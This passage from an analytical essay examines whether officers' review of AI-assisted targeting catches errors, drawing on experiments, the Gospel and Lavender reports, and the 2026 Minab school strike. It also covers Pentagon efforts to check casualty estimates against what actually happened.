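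The criticism is fair, because Dorsey's prediction that officers will drift towards approval is an assumption about people, and software made participants in this large military sample more reluctant to approve. The experiment also comes closest to addressing casualty estimates, since the participants evidently took the expected harm into account.

Officers' reluctance to approve AI recommendations doesn't show that they can notice wrong ones. Suppose 5% of recommendations are wrong, and officers approve 60% of recommendations without an explanation and 70% with one. If they approve right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, then out of 1,000 recommendations they approve 30 wrong strikes without explanations and 35 with them. In both cases, 5% of the approved strikes are wrong. An explanation improves the review only if it helps officers reject wrong recommendations, and a convincing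 explanation of a wrong target could make them more likely to approve it.

The participants also considered the stated harm when deciding whether to accept or doubt a recommendation, but they apparently didn't have to judge whether the stated harm was accurate. A soldier who becomes more careful when the estimate is 30 deaths may approve the same strike quickly if the software wrongly estimates 3.

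The extra suspicion of machines could disappear in practice, because an officer may treat a report as human intelligence if software drafts it and an analyst sends it on under their own name. Survey participants also have no commander waiting for an answer and no list of targets to review before morning.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found neither bias nor aversion. They showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films of a person approaching friendly troops with, for example, a rifle or a camera. The officers were asked to shoot, by clicking a mouse, only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some films had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

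The labels made no detectable difference, whether right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes enough to ignore them. With 81 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. If the result is right, it is a problem for enthusiasts as well as critics, because a force gains nothing from accurate labels that its soldiers ignore. It also fits the other research, in which people resist wrong advice fairly well when they can see the thing for themselves.

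Very few of these participants were senior enough to approve a large strike. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers who might be, at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, which shows each person a series of invented systems with randomly varied features to estimate how much each feature matters. The officers rated how far they trusted military AI in nine scenarios of a large war.

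On a scale from 0 to 1, senior officers' trust in Lushenko's study averaged 0.70 for AI with the highest stated precision and 0.59 for AI with the lowest. They trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more with some human control and under international regulation. These preferences are reasonable, and they are evidence against the idea that senior officers simply defer to machines. But Lushenko measured attitudes, and his officers had no recommendations to check. They also had to accept the stated precision as given, much as cadets did with the claim of extensive testing.

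Shereshevsky thinks the number of targets is the larger danger. He imagines a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and software that finds 50 a day. Even a reviewer who kept catching the same share of errors would let through ten times as many wrong strikes if the software made ten times as many recommendations.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot

Two accidents show why simply telling officers to trust machines less, or to trust them more, would not help. In the first, in 1988, the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and acted on their own wrong judgement.

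In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The system is supposed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Horowitz and Kahn describe a mixture of human and machine failures, in which the automated aid made an error and the established practice was to default to the automated settings.

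The *Vincennes* crew rejected correct advice that might have saved the people on Flight 655, while the Patriot crews accepted wrong advice and killed three people in 2003 who might have lived if the crews had trusted their system less. Both had to decide quickly about aircraft they knew mainly through their instruments. Two accidents can't show which mistake is more common, since nobody investigates the occasions when a crew and its system were both right.

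The *Vincennes* case also shows that algorithm aversion can endanger civilians. Rejecting a correct strike recommendation usually loses the force a target, but rejecting a correct warning that civilians are present can kill them. A tool that searches for schools near a target is therefore useful only if officers believe its warnings.

Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that late human intervention is the least reliable way to fix an algorithm's errors, because time is short and information is incomplete. The medical research gives this some support, but the cadets' results suggest that it is too broad, since a person can catch errors in seconds when the evidence is on the screen. The argument is much stronger for casualty estimates, because most of the evidence for them is not on the screen.

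### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have given serving officers a mix of right and wrong casualty estimates and measured how often they noticed the errors. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to design. It would need officers who approve strikes in their normal jobs, working with their usual screens and legal advisers, and plans for which the organisers know the right answer.

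Suppose 400 officers each review 40 plans in a day, two of which are wrong. One wrong plan might estimate that 3 people are in a building that holds 30, and the other might list a school as a barracks. The low error rate matters because an officer who is shown a mistake in every second plan will be much more alert than one who is shown two in a day. In the cadets' experiment, about half of the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues also cite evidence that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate.

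The organisers would divide the officers at random into four groups of 100:

| | Two minutes for each plan | Twenty minutes for each plan |
|---|---|---|
| The plan alone | Group A | Group B |
| The plan and recent drone footage of the building | Group C | Group D |

Each group would see 200 wrong plans and 3,800 right ones. If a group rejected 30% of its wrong plans, the true rate would probably be within six or seven percentage points of that. The margin would be a little wider if we allow for each officer reviewing two wrong plans, since one person's decisions may be similar. The organisers should calculate the rate separately for plans with wrong estimates and plans with wrong buildings, and compare each with the share of right plans the group rejected. They should also record when officers ask for more information, which may be the best response in a real headquarters.

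If officers in groups A and B rejected wrong estimates no more often than right ones, their approval would not filter out bad estimates, and extra time would not help. If only groups C and D could tell wrong estimates from right ones, approval could be real control, but a force that relied on it would have to give officers a second source of evidence. If group D succeeded and group C failed, whether review works would depend on the pace of the campaign.

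A small addition would test Dorsey's claim about thresholds. Half of the officers in each group would learn that strikes with an estimate above 20 go to a higher level, and that this limit has no bearing on whether a strike is lawful. The other half wouldn't learn of any limit. For the same target, some officers would see an estimate of 18 and others 22, and each would say whether the harm was excessive before deciding what to do with the plan. The limit would be replacing officers' judgement, as Dorsey claims, if those who knew of it found 22 excessive far more often than 18, while the others answered much the same for both.

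A staff college could run all of this in a few weeks. The hardest thing to find would be real plans for which someone has established how many people were actually in the building.

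## What review caught and missed in Gaza and Iran

In the wars in Gaza and Iran, people reviewed thousands of real strike plans under pressures that no survey can reproduce. Neither Israel nor the United States has published its records of those reviews, so outsiders don't know how long they took or how many targets the reviewers rejected. Most of the evidence comes from officers and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously, usually about strikes that went wrong. If an analyst had a clinic removed from the Iran target list, nobody outside the command has heard about it. The anonymous accounts can show how a wrong target got through review, but not what share of wrong targets the reviewers stopped.

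### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel reportedly used two AI decision-support systems to find targets in Gaza. One, the Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures that militants may be using, and an analyst decides whether to adopt each recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that his analysts used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year and had produced 100 in a day with the new system.

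Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants. The best-known account of it is an April 2024 investigation by two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed six intelligence officers. The officers said that developers trained Lavender on data about known militants, and that it then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. That number depends on the cut-off score the military chose. A lower cut-off would have produced a longer list, with more people who only looked like militants in the data, such as a man using a phone that had once belonged to a fighter.

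The officers said staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not militants. The true number could be higher or lower, because the staff compared Lavender's answers with their own view of who was a militant.

### Twenty seconds for each name

One officer told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving it, and others said the main check was that the person was a man, since the armed groups' fighters are men. This check catches only some errors, because a woman on the list was almost certainly a mistake but a man could be one too. If 10 of every 100 names are wrong and 3 of those 10 belong to women, removing the women leaves 97 names, 7 of them wrong, and the error rate falls from 10% to about 7%. The other seven are men, so spending longer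 on the same check would not catch them.

A shortage of time doesn't fully explain such short reviews. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At five minutes each, it takes about 3,080 hours, which 40 officers could do in ten working days, and a large army at war could presumably have found 40 officers. But the officers interviewed said nobody required them to examine the intelligence behind a name, and five minutes would have helped little if they had nothing further to look at.

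The Israeli military denies much of this. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. It did not say how long those examinations took.

Kahn and colleagues, who ran the experiment with West Point cadets, doubt the 20-second account in light of later reporting. An officer's account of his own work in the first weeks of a war can be accurate and still not describe how other units worked, or how his own unit worked six months later. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that some reviews were very short, but weak evidence of how long a typical review took.

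The twenty seconds covered only the decision to accept a man as a target. Other staff still had to find him, choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians would be with him. The military used the phone-based model for that estimate and applied thresholds of up to 20 civilians for junior members. These later steps could take hours without anyone checking again whether the man was a fighter.

### A thousand targets in a day

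US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based partly on interviews with officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. The average was one target every 86 seconds. Shoker and Dorsey's figure of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 342 a day, or one every four minutes.

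The pace slowed during the campaign. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the American total at 5,500 targets by 11 March, which implies about 460 a day in the first 12 days and just under 290 a day after that. Israel had carried out more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets by 11 March, so a count of strikes can be nearly double a count of targets. A commander may also approve a whole base at once, so neither count gives the number of decisions.

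Critics often quote the 86 seconds as if it were the time somebody had for each target. It would be, if a single team had done all the work on the day. In general:

time per target = (number of teams × hours each team works) ÷ number of targets

The table applies this to 1,000 targets, with invented staffing.

| Who does the work | Total working time | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| One team, on the day of the strikes | 24 hours | 86 seconds |
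| 25 teams, on the day of the strikes | 600 hours | 36 minutes |
| 10 teams, eight hours a day for the 30 days before | 2,400 hours | 2 hours 24 minutes |
| One commander approving the whole list in an eight-hour day | 8 hours | 29 seconds |

The tempo is the same in every row, so it can't prove that review was shallow. A force may also combine the last two rows, with staff who spend over two hours on each target and a commander who has half a minute. The commander's approval would then add very little, but the staff would still have reviewed the target seriously.

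The best defence of a fast campaign is the preparation done before the war, and in Iran much of it was done long before. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* cites an official who said that specialised analysts designate a building as a target years in advance, with several layers of oversight. But once the building is in the database, nobody necessarily looks at it again until someone considers a strike. The list of potential targets for the opening phase ran into the thousands, and it was unclear whether staff had verified each one.

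Even careful work done years ahead can be out of date by the day of the attack, so a fixed site needs a second, much shorter review just before the strike to check what has changed. There was little time for that review. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault had shortened the period for finalising targets. In earlier wars, staff had taken hours to draw up lists of proposed targets, including checking how they fit the operation's objectives, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

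The software cut the time needed to assemble lists to minutes. That time doesn't include verifying what is on them, so it doesn't show that anyone checked a building in those minutes. Checking an old record against new imagery still needed an analyst, and having a list ready so quickly creates pressure not to wait for that check.

### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The Iranian working week starts on Saturday, and between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. US forces were attacking a Revolutionary Guards naval base on the same block. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh on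 the school.

The school building had once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that somebody had fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, removed nearby watchtowers and opened three public entrances. Later images showed a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. An Associated Press reconstruction archived by Airwars reports that some pupils were children of Guard officers, but this remaining connection with the base didn't make the school a military objective.

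The death toll varies by source. A March background note from Amnesty International (2026) cited an Iranian figure of 168 dead. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, cited Iranian state media for at least 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people. Somebody may have confused the total with the number of children, since 168 is given for both. A later Iranian figure supports the lower total. It appears in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a summary of an Iranian broadcast by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives a later Amnesty count.

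| Source | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as cited by Cohen and colleagues | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Iranian officials, as cited by The New York Times | At least 175 | Most |
| Iranian broadcaster Press TV, as cited by Sputnik | 168 | 123 |
| Airwars, from a search for individual names | At least 157 | The vast majority |
| Amnesty International, as cited by Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
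| Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The Airwars count is probably the safest minimum. Its researchers used dozens of sources to identify the dead by name and rebuilt family trees to link siblings and parents. By any of these counts, the strike caused a large part of the war's harm to children. According to official figures quoted by Amnesty International USA, US and Israeli air strikes had killed at least 383 children by 7 April, nearly a third of them at this one school.

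### How the old record survived each check

The first safeguard was the target record. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the military's database of possible targets, had coded the school building as a military target. Officers at Central Command used that data to create the coordinates for the strike, people briefed on the preliminary findings told the New York Times. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the database's automated replacement, MARS, is years late and that Congress's audit office criticised long-standing deficiencies in the system in 2020.

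Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. When the war's planners made the navy their top priority, they relied on records the agency had little reason to keep current.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change in a digital tool. But the tool wasn't connected to the main target database, and the information never reached the people building the strike list. At least two intelligence databases have never had such a connection. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times over the years, but no one corrected the official record.

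The analyst's note, written seven years before the strike, shows that people can spot bad targets. But the approving commander could consider the analyst's doubt only if someone transferred it from one computer system to another, which makes it harder to rely on the commander's review.

The next opportunity was target vetting, the optional check in which intelligence agencies confirm what a target is. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official said skipping that step for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely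 find people to do the work.

In early July, CNN cited three people familiar with the decisions, who said the platform for developing targets contained alerts about intelligence that was years old and needed checking again. According to sofokleous10.gr's *CNN* (2026), a Greek summary of the report, a senior officer had to approve adding a flagged site to the strike list. Commanders approved some sites without the new check. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets, and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school.

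If CNN's sources are right, the safeguard worked as its designers intended until the final human decision. The software identified a problem that a busy officer could miss, stopped the process and referred the decision to someone with the authority to refuse. That person, or several people, had enough information to know that someone should check again. By Singh's three tests, they had legal agency and perhaps some comprehension, but believed they had no time.

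They may also have been looking at a great many warnings. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing CNN, reports that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was over ten years old, and that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. That order makes military sense, since a missile launcher can move and shoot back, but it left fixed buildings largely unverified on the first day, even though planners could most easily have checked those months earlier. If most records carry the same warning about their age, the warning does little to help reviewers find the few dangerous ones.

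Analysts could still have cleared the backlog with a modest delay. Suppose 500 of 1,000 first-day targets carried a warning, and that comparing one record with a recent image took an hour. Fifty analysts could have finished in ten hours. For a list of 5,000 with the same share of warnings, they would need about a week of eight-hour days. The numbers in this example are invented, but an hour is probably more than an analyst needs to spot a football pitch at a site listed as a naval facility. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the agency responsible for satellite imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts working with the regional commands.

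Ranking the targets didn't screen out the school either. According to Reader Supported News, planners could generate target lists from the database in Maven and adjust them to favour measures such as distance to the target or the probability of destroying it. A large undefended building at known coordinates does well on both. Nothing in that account suggests that older evidence lowered a target's rank. The school, still classified as a Guards facility, was among the targets recommended for the first day.

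Officials told Bloomberg that no one from the military's civilian harm teams reviewed the site, partly because of staff cuts and partly because planners had not involved the teams. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine. Reviewers map the civilian surroundings and propose less dangerous ways to strike, so they would have had reason to check what stood around the base. Bloomberg does not say whether that would have been enough.

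A judge advocate was probably of little use here because, as Just Security points out, a legal review based on the DIA's old classification would not have revealed the error.

Commanders may have had one last chance to correct the mistake during the attack. Bloomberg reports that two missiles hit the school and its grounds, while Just Security, writing when only the preliminary findings were known, describes three. Just Security says the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first explosion and phoned parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Nobody has said publicly whether any American saw the result of the first hit before the next missile arrived. If planners had programmed all the missiles in advance and nobody was watching, the commander who approved the strike could not have corrected the mistake after the first hit.

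### Why a casualty estimate would not have revealed the school

The Pentagon has not published a casualty estimate for the strike or confirmed that staff produced one. The likely contents of such an estimate must therefore be inferred from the method, but that inference is fairly safe.

The method counts people inside a target only if the folder indicates that civilians use it. Because the school was recorded as part of a naval base, the estimate would not have included its pupils.

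| | Recorded as a Guards facility | Recorded as a school |
|---|---|---|
| Children inside, as the estimate would count them | 0 | 170 to 264 |
| Effect on the plan | Goes ahead if the surroundings are clear | Stops at the no-strike list |

The estimated total was not necessarily zero. Airwars lists an adjacent pharmacy among the places hit, and an analyst who spotted it might have estimated a few casualties there. A commander could then have weighed that small, carefully calculated number against a Revolutionary Guards naval facility and reasonably found it acceptable. Just Security similarly concludes that an officer who believed the building was an empty military facility might have expected minimal civilian harm, which would satisfy the legal test of proportionality on its face, but on false premises.

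Because of the wrong record, the staff also had no reason to take the simplest precaution, which was to strike at night, when the school would be empty. A naval office is much the same target at midnight as at 10:45 a.m. A force that has to attack fixed sites using unverified records could schedule the strikes for hours when a school or workplace would be closed, though this would make things worse wherever families had moved in.

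The inference has one weak point, because casualty analysts do more than arithmetic. They also have to check a recent image of the target for signs of civilian use, or warn the commander that none exists. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used for Minab was seven years old, which dates it to about 2019. According to Bloomberg, an image from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An analyst who checked the old imagery for signs of a school might therefore have found them.

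An analyst who followed that step closely might have stopped the strike. But identifying the target is someone else's job. The Minab target was also harder to question than a new one, because a record that has been in an official database for over ten years looks as if many people have already checked it.

### The dispute over AI

Officials at first played down the role of AI, telling the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they saw as a common and sometimes devastating human mistake. The newspaper added that Claude did not directly create targets. Former military leaders quoted by Semafor also downplayed AI's role, arguing that fixed sites come from a list that people compiled over decades.

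An earlier mistake, made without AI but very similar to the one in Minab, supports them. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly concluded that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

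By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry still traced the error to old intelligence, but were also telling Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Why they expected this is unclear. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

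The Bloomberg and CNN accounts seem to conflict. One describes staff waiting for a warning, and the other describes commanders overriding warnings that appeared. Both can be true if the alerts were in the target-development platform and did not carry over into Maven, where much of the later work took place. An officer who saw no warning in Maven could then have assumed that somebody had checked the record. Neither account confirms this, and the two sets of sources may simply disagree.

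The Bloomberg officials describe a kind of automation bias in which staff seem to have skipped a check because they believed the software was doing it. Most experiments instead measure whether people follow a wrong answer the software gives them. The experiments with prescribing software did find something similar to what the officials describe, as people who had the software looked things up less often.

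The former officials are probably right that AI did not create the error, but it may still have contributed to the deaths. Shereshevsky's point about volume applies to old records too. If software lets a staff prepare ten times as many targets for the first day, the list will contain about ten times as many sites that have become civilian since they were last checked, even if the database is no worse. The staff will also have less time to check each target, unless the force adds analysts or delays the attack.

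Just Security raises another possibility, that Maven gave an old classification "a false aura of analytical confidence" when passing it on. This is plausible but unproven, and it would be hard to establish without seeing the screens the officers saw.

The strongest evidence that software could have prevented the strike is that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies reviewers may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter. The person said these functions have already caught some anomalies. This is one unnamed person's account and includes no numbers. But the check is technically simple, since the school had been online for years and appeared in public mapping data. The Pentagon used AI to assemble target lists because it wanted speed, and it could have used AI to check them for the same reason,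 but apparently nobody had asked for that in time.

### An investigation nobody has released

Bloomberg reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. President Trump blamed Iran a week later. The White House promised in March that the Pentagon would release a full report, but in July Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

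Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that analysts finished the first two stages of the military's standard three-stage assessment of the strike within a week. In the third stage, the DIA would normally study all the relevant imagery and intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered it to. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the formal investigation, by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third stage.

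The general submitted his findings to Central Command in April. The official said the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. Other sources told Cohen that Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved. If so, commanders still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the interviews.

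A United Nations fact-finding mission, whose findings are not binding, was the first to reach a conclusion. In September it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a strike the same day that killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission found that US forces had not taken every practicable step to check whether the building was a lawful target, and it described this failure as worse than negligence.

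Just Security had been more cautious in the spring. It argued that the failure to verify the site was itself a breach of the law of war, because the site was a fixed building that anyone could see in commercial satellite images. But it said a war crimes prosecution would probably fail, since the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and nobody in the chain seemed to have known that the building was a school. It called dereliction of duty under US military law the more realistic charge, because negligence is enough.

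Just Security had said command responsibility was unlikely without evidence that someone had specifically warned the commanders of the misclassification. CNN's later report about the warnings makes that analysis somewhat less favourable to them. An alert that a record is old is a good reason to doubt the record, though it is not a warning that the building is a school. An officer who overrode the alert would find it hard to argue that relying on the record was reasonable.

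Iran has begun its own legal action in the United States and four European countries, Sputnik reported on 22 November. American courts and lawmakers would learn more from the Pentagon's investigation of the school strike, but Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Pentagon had apparently still not released it by early December. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the department to send the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials say the work has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon says publicly that the investigation is still under way.

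## Whether casualty estimates are compared with what happened

The Minab inquiry covers one strike, so even a full public report on it would not show how often casualty estimates are right. That requires comparing many past estimates with the harm that followed. Analysts have urged the Pentagon to make such comparisons since 2010, but none appears to be public. If the estimation method had a good record, a commander who reads an estimate of three casualties could reasonably rely on it, even if nobody in the room could check it.

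### How the comparison works

To compare an estimate with what happened, staff first save the estimate as it stood when the commander approved the strike, and record the weapon, the time and the source of the population figure. Someone then establishes how many civilians the strike killed and injured. Analysts compare the estimated and actual totals across groups of similar strikes, because a single strike that causes 9 casualties after an estimate of 3 could be bad luck.

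The grouping matters, as these invented results for 300 strikes show:

| Kind of strike (100 of each) | Casualties estimated | Casualties found on the ground | Casualties found from the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned, after watching the building | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| Planned, from an old record | 50 | 200 | 20 |
| Dynamic, with a field estimate | 100 | 240 | 50 |
| All 300 | 200 | 500 | 90 |

Going by the ground counts, a commander could trust an estimate for a building that somebody had watched, but not one based on an old record, which would be too low by a factor of four on average. Multiplying every estimate by 2.5 would correct the overall total, but it would make the estimates for watched buildings more than twice as high as they should be.

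The estimate and the count also have to measure the same thing. US estimates combine deaths and injuries, so comparing them with a count of deaths alone makes them look too high. Many plans give the estimate only as "low", without a number. For those, analysts can calculate what share of the strikes rated "low" harmed civilians.

Casualty thresholds complicate the comparison. Suppose bombing any one of 100 buildings would cause 20 casualties, and the staff estimate 10 for half of them and 30 for the rest. The average estimate is right, but if commanders approve only plans with an estimate of 20 or less, the force bombs the 50 buildings with an estimate of 10, and every strike causes twice the predicted casualties. A method that is accurate on average can therefore underestimate casualties for the strikes that go ahead, which are the ones a commander needs to know about.

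### The rule of three

Some errors are rare but very serious, such as an estimate below 5 for a building where 50 people die. Suppose analysts check 300 strikes and find no such case. The true rate could still be above zero. If the error occurs in a share *p* of strikes, the chance that *n* independent strikes include no case is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is given by:

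(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 strikes, the 95% upper bound is about 1%.

The bound holds only if the strikes are independent and analysts notice every error. Attacks planned from the same neglected database are not independent, even if there are 300 of them. If analysts notice only a share *d* of errors, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *d*). After 300 strikes with no error noticed, the error rate could still be 2% if analysts notice half of the errors, or 10% if they notice one in ten.

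### Why a check from the air flatters the estimate

After a strike, staff usually study video and satellite images. These can show a collapsed roof, but not the people under it or those who died later in hospital. Reviewers may also start from the belief that led to the strike, so that if the target folder lists a building as a barracks, they assume bodies outside it are dead fighters.

Two cases described by Airwars show how hard it can be to identify civilians on video. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, US-led forces killed a child after mistaking the child for "an unknown heavy object" that someone was dragging. Reviewers recognised a small person when they replayed the footage on a 62-inch television. In Raqqa, Syria, in December 2016, the forces watched a building for six hours, wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests, and killed at least seven civilians.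 The Ramadi case suggests that careful review can help, but if the forces in Raqqa could not tell civilians from fighters after six hours, reviewers probably can't do so from a few minutes of video taken after an explosion.

In the table above, the aerial check finds 90 of the 500 casualties. Staff who trusted it would conclude that their estimates were more than double the true figure, when they were less than half of it. They would also miss the problem with old records, because the estimates for all three kinds of strike would look cautious. If they then adjusted the method to fit the aerial count, they would make it less accurate.

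### Counting on the ground

The best-known ground survey is by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, who visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and published their findings in the New York Times Magazine in November 2017. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian. The coalition's figures implied about one in 157, a rate 31 times lower. Khan and Gopal worked in places that Islamic State had held, so the ratio may not apply to the whole campaign, but the choice of towns is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

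In December 2021 the New York Times published another investigation by Khan, based on more than 1,300 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian harm. The military's investigators had hardly ever visited a site or interviewed survivors. They attributed about 4% of cases to mistaking civilians for fighters, but at the sites Khan visited, such mistakes accounted for 17% of incidents and nearly a third of the casualties. A casualty estimate can't reveal this kind of mistake, so a military that undercounts it will think its estimates are better than they are.

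*“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) recounts how officials described two of the worst cases. A general told senators that US forces had "mistakenly struck" a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, killing 42 people. After a 2019 strike killed dozens of women and children, Central Command called any civilian deaths "accidental". Both descriptions may be true, but a force can't tell an isolated accident from a recurring fault until it compares results across many strikes.

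The undercount varies too much for a simple correction. According to Airwars, the United States has conceded 3% of even the lowest estimate of civilian harm in the battle of Deir Ezzor, in Syria, but over a third of the casualties alleged in Mosul. In Somalia, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, while the US military confirms five.

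Outside counts also have weaknesses. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars rates a claim as "fair" when it has two or more credible sources, but local sources can be wrong about who was a civilian, and some deaths go unreported. Official denials can also be reversed. US Africa Command, which runs operations in Somalia, announced that an April 2018 strike near El Buur had killed no civilians, then admitted two deaths a year later, according to The Intercept (2019).

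### The 2022 plan and the inspector general

In January 2022, soon after Khan's second investigation, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin announced an overhaul of how the military monitors and documents civilian deaths, Airwars reported. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, published that August, set 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a deadline of September 2025. It included a shared data platform for harm reports, teams at the major commands to assess them, and a steering committee of senior officials.

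The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, evaluated the plan in a report dated 13 May. By February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives according to the report's main text, or six according to its appendix, but progress then stopped. That month the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed major cuts, and the Army secretary recommended scrapping the plan altogether. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but many offices acted as if he had. The department had not fully implemented any objective by the deadline.

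The data platform was due to start operating on 1 October 2025. The Army had finished three of the five milestones, but user tests showed that the platform was still unusable, and the Army then stopped paying for it. The steering committee met seven times up to December 2024 and had not met again by September 2025. Many commands reassigned their civilian harm staff, and one command official said they had largely given up these personnel and the related functions by March 2025. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which had also lost most of its staff, needed the platform for three of the nine purposes Congress gave it.

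Restoring the money would not have been enough to make estimates comparable with outcomes. The DoD Inspector General found that the Joint Staff had set no minimum standards for the assessment cells, such as a common list of questions or sources to consult, so two commands could have examined the same strike and reached different totals. The Joint Staff also had not defined how certain an officer must be to claim positive identification, which makes it hard to check whether identifications made at a given level of certainty are right. In 2024 the Pentagon rejected advice from Congress's audit office to set performance measures for the plan, so it had no agreed way to tell whether the plan was reducing harm.

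Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the department was complying with the law because it had appointed a responsible official and the center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a compliance plan and promised a review of the policy by the end of 2026. The Joint Staff disputed several findings but, according to the DoD Inspector General, supplied no further evidence. The Inspector General concluded only that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, which federal law requires. According to an analysis in Just Security, the same findings are evidence that the Pentagon is already breaking the law. A former head of harm assessments at the center called the evaluation a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026).

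The report appeared while the top US commander in the Iran war was dismissing reports of civilian casualties and saying that his forces had no way to corroborate reported strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept wrote that the abandoned platform could have served for such checks. This is only partly true, because investigators would still have had to gather the findings that the database stores. In July, ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that his cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties on civilian harm (The Intercept, 2026).

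### Somalia after Maven

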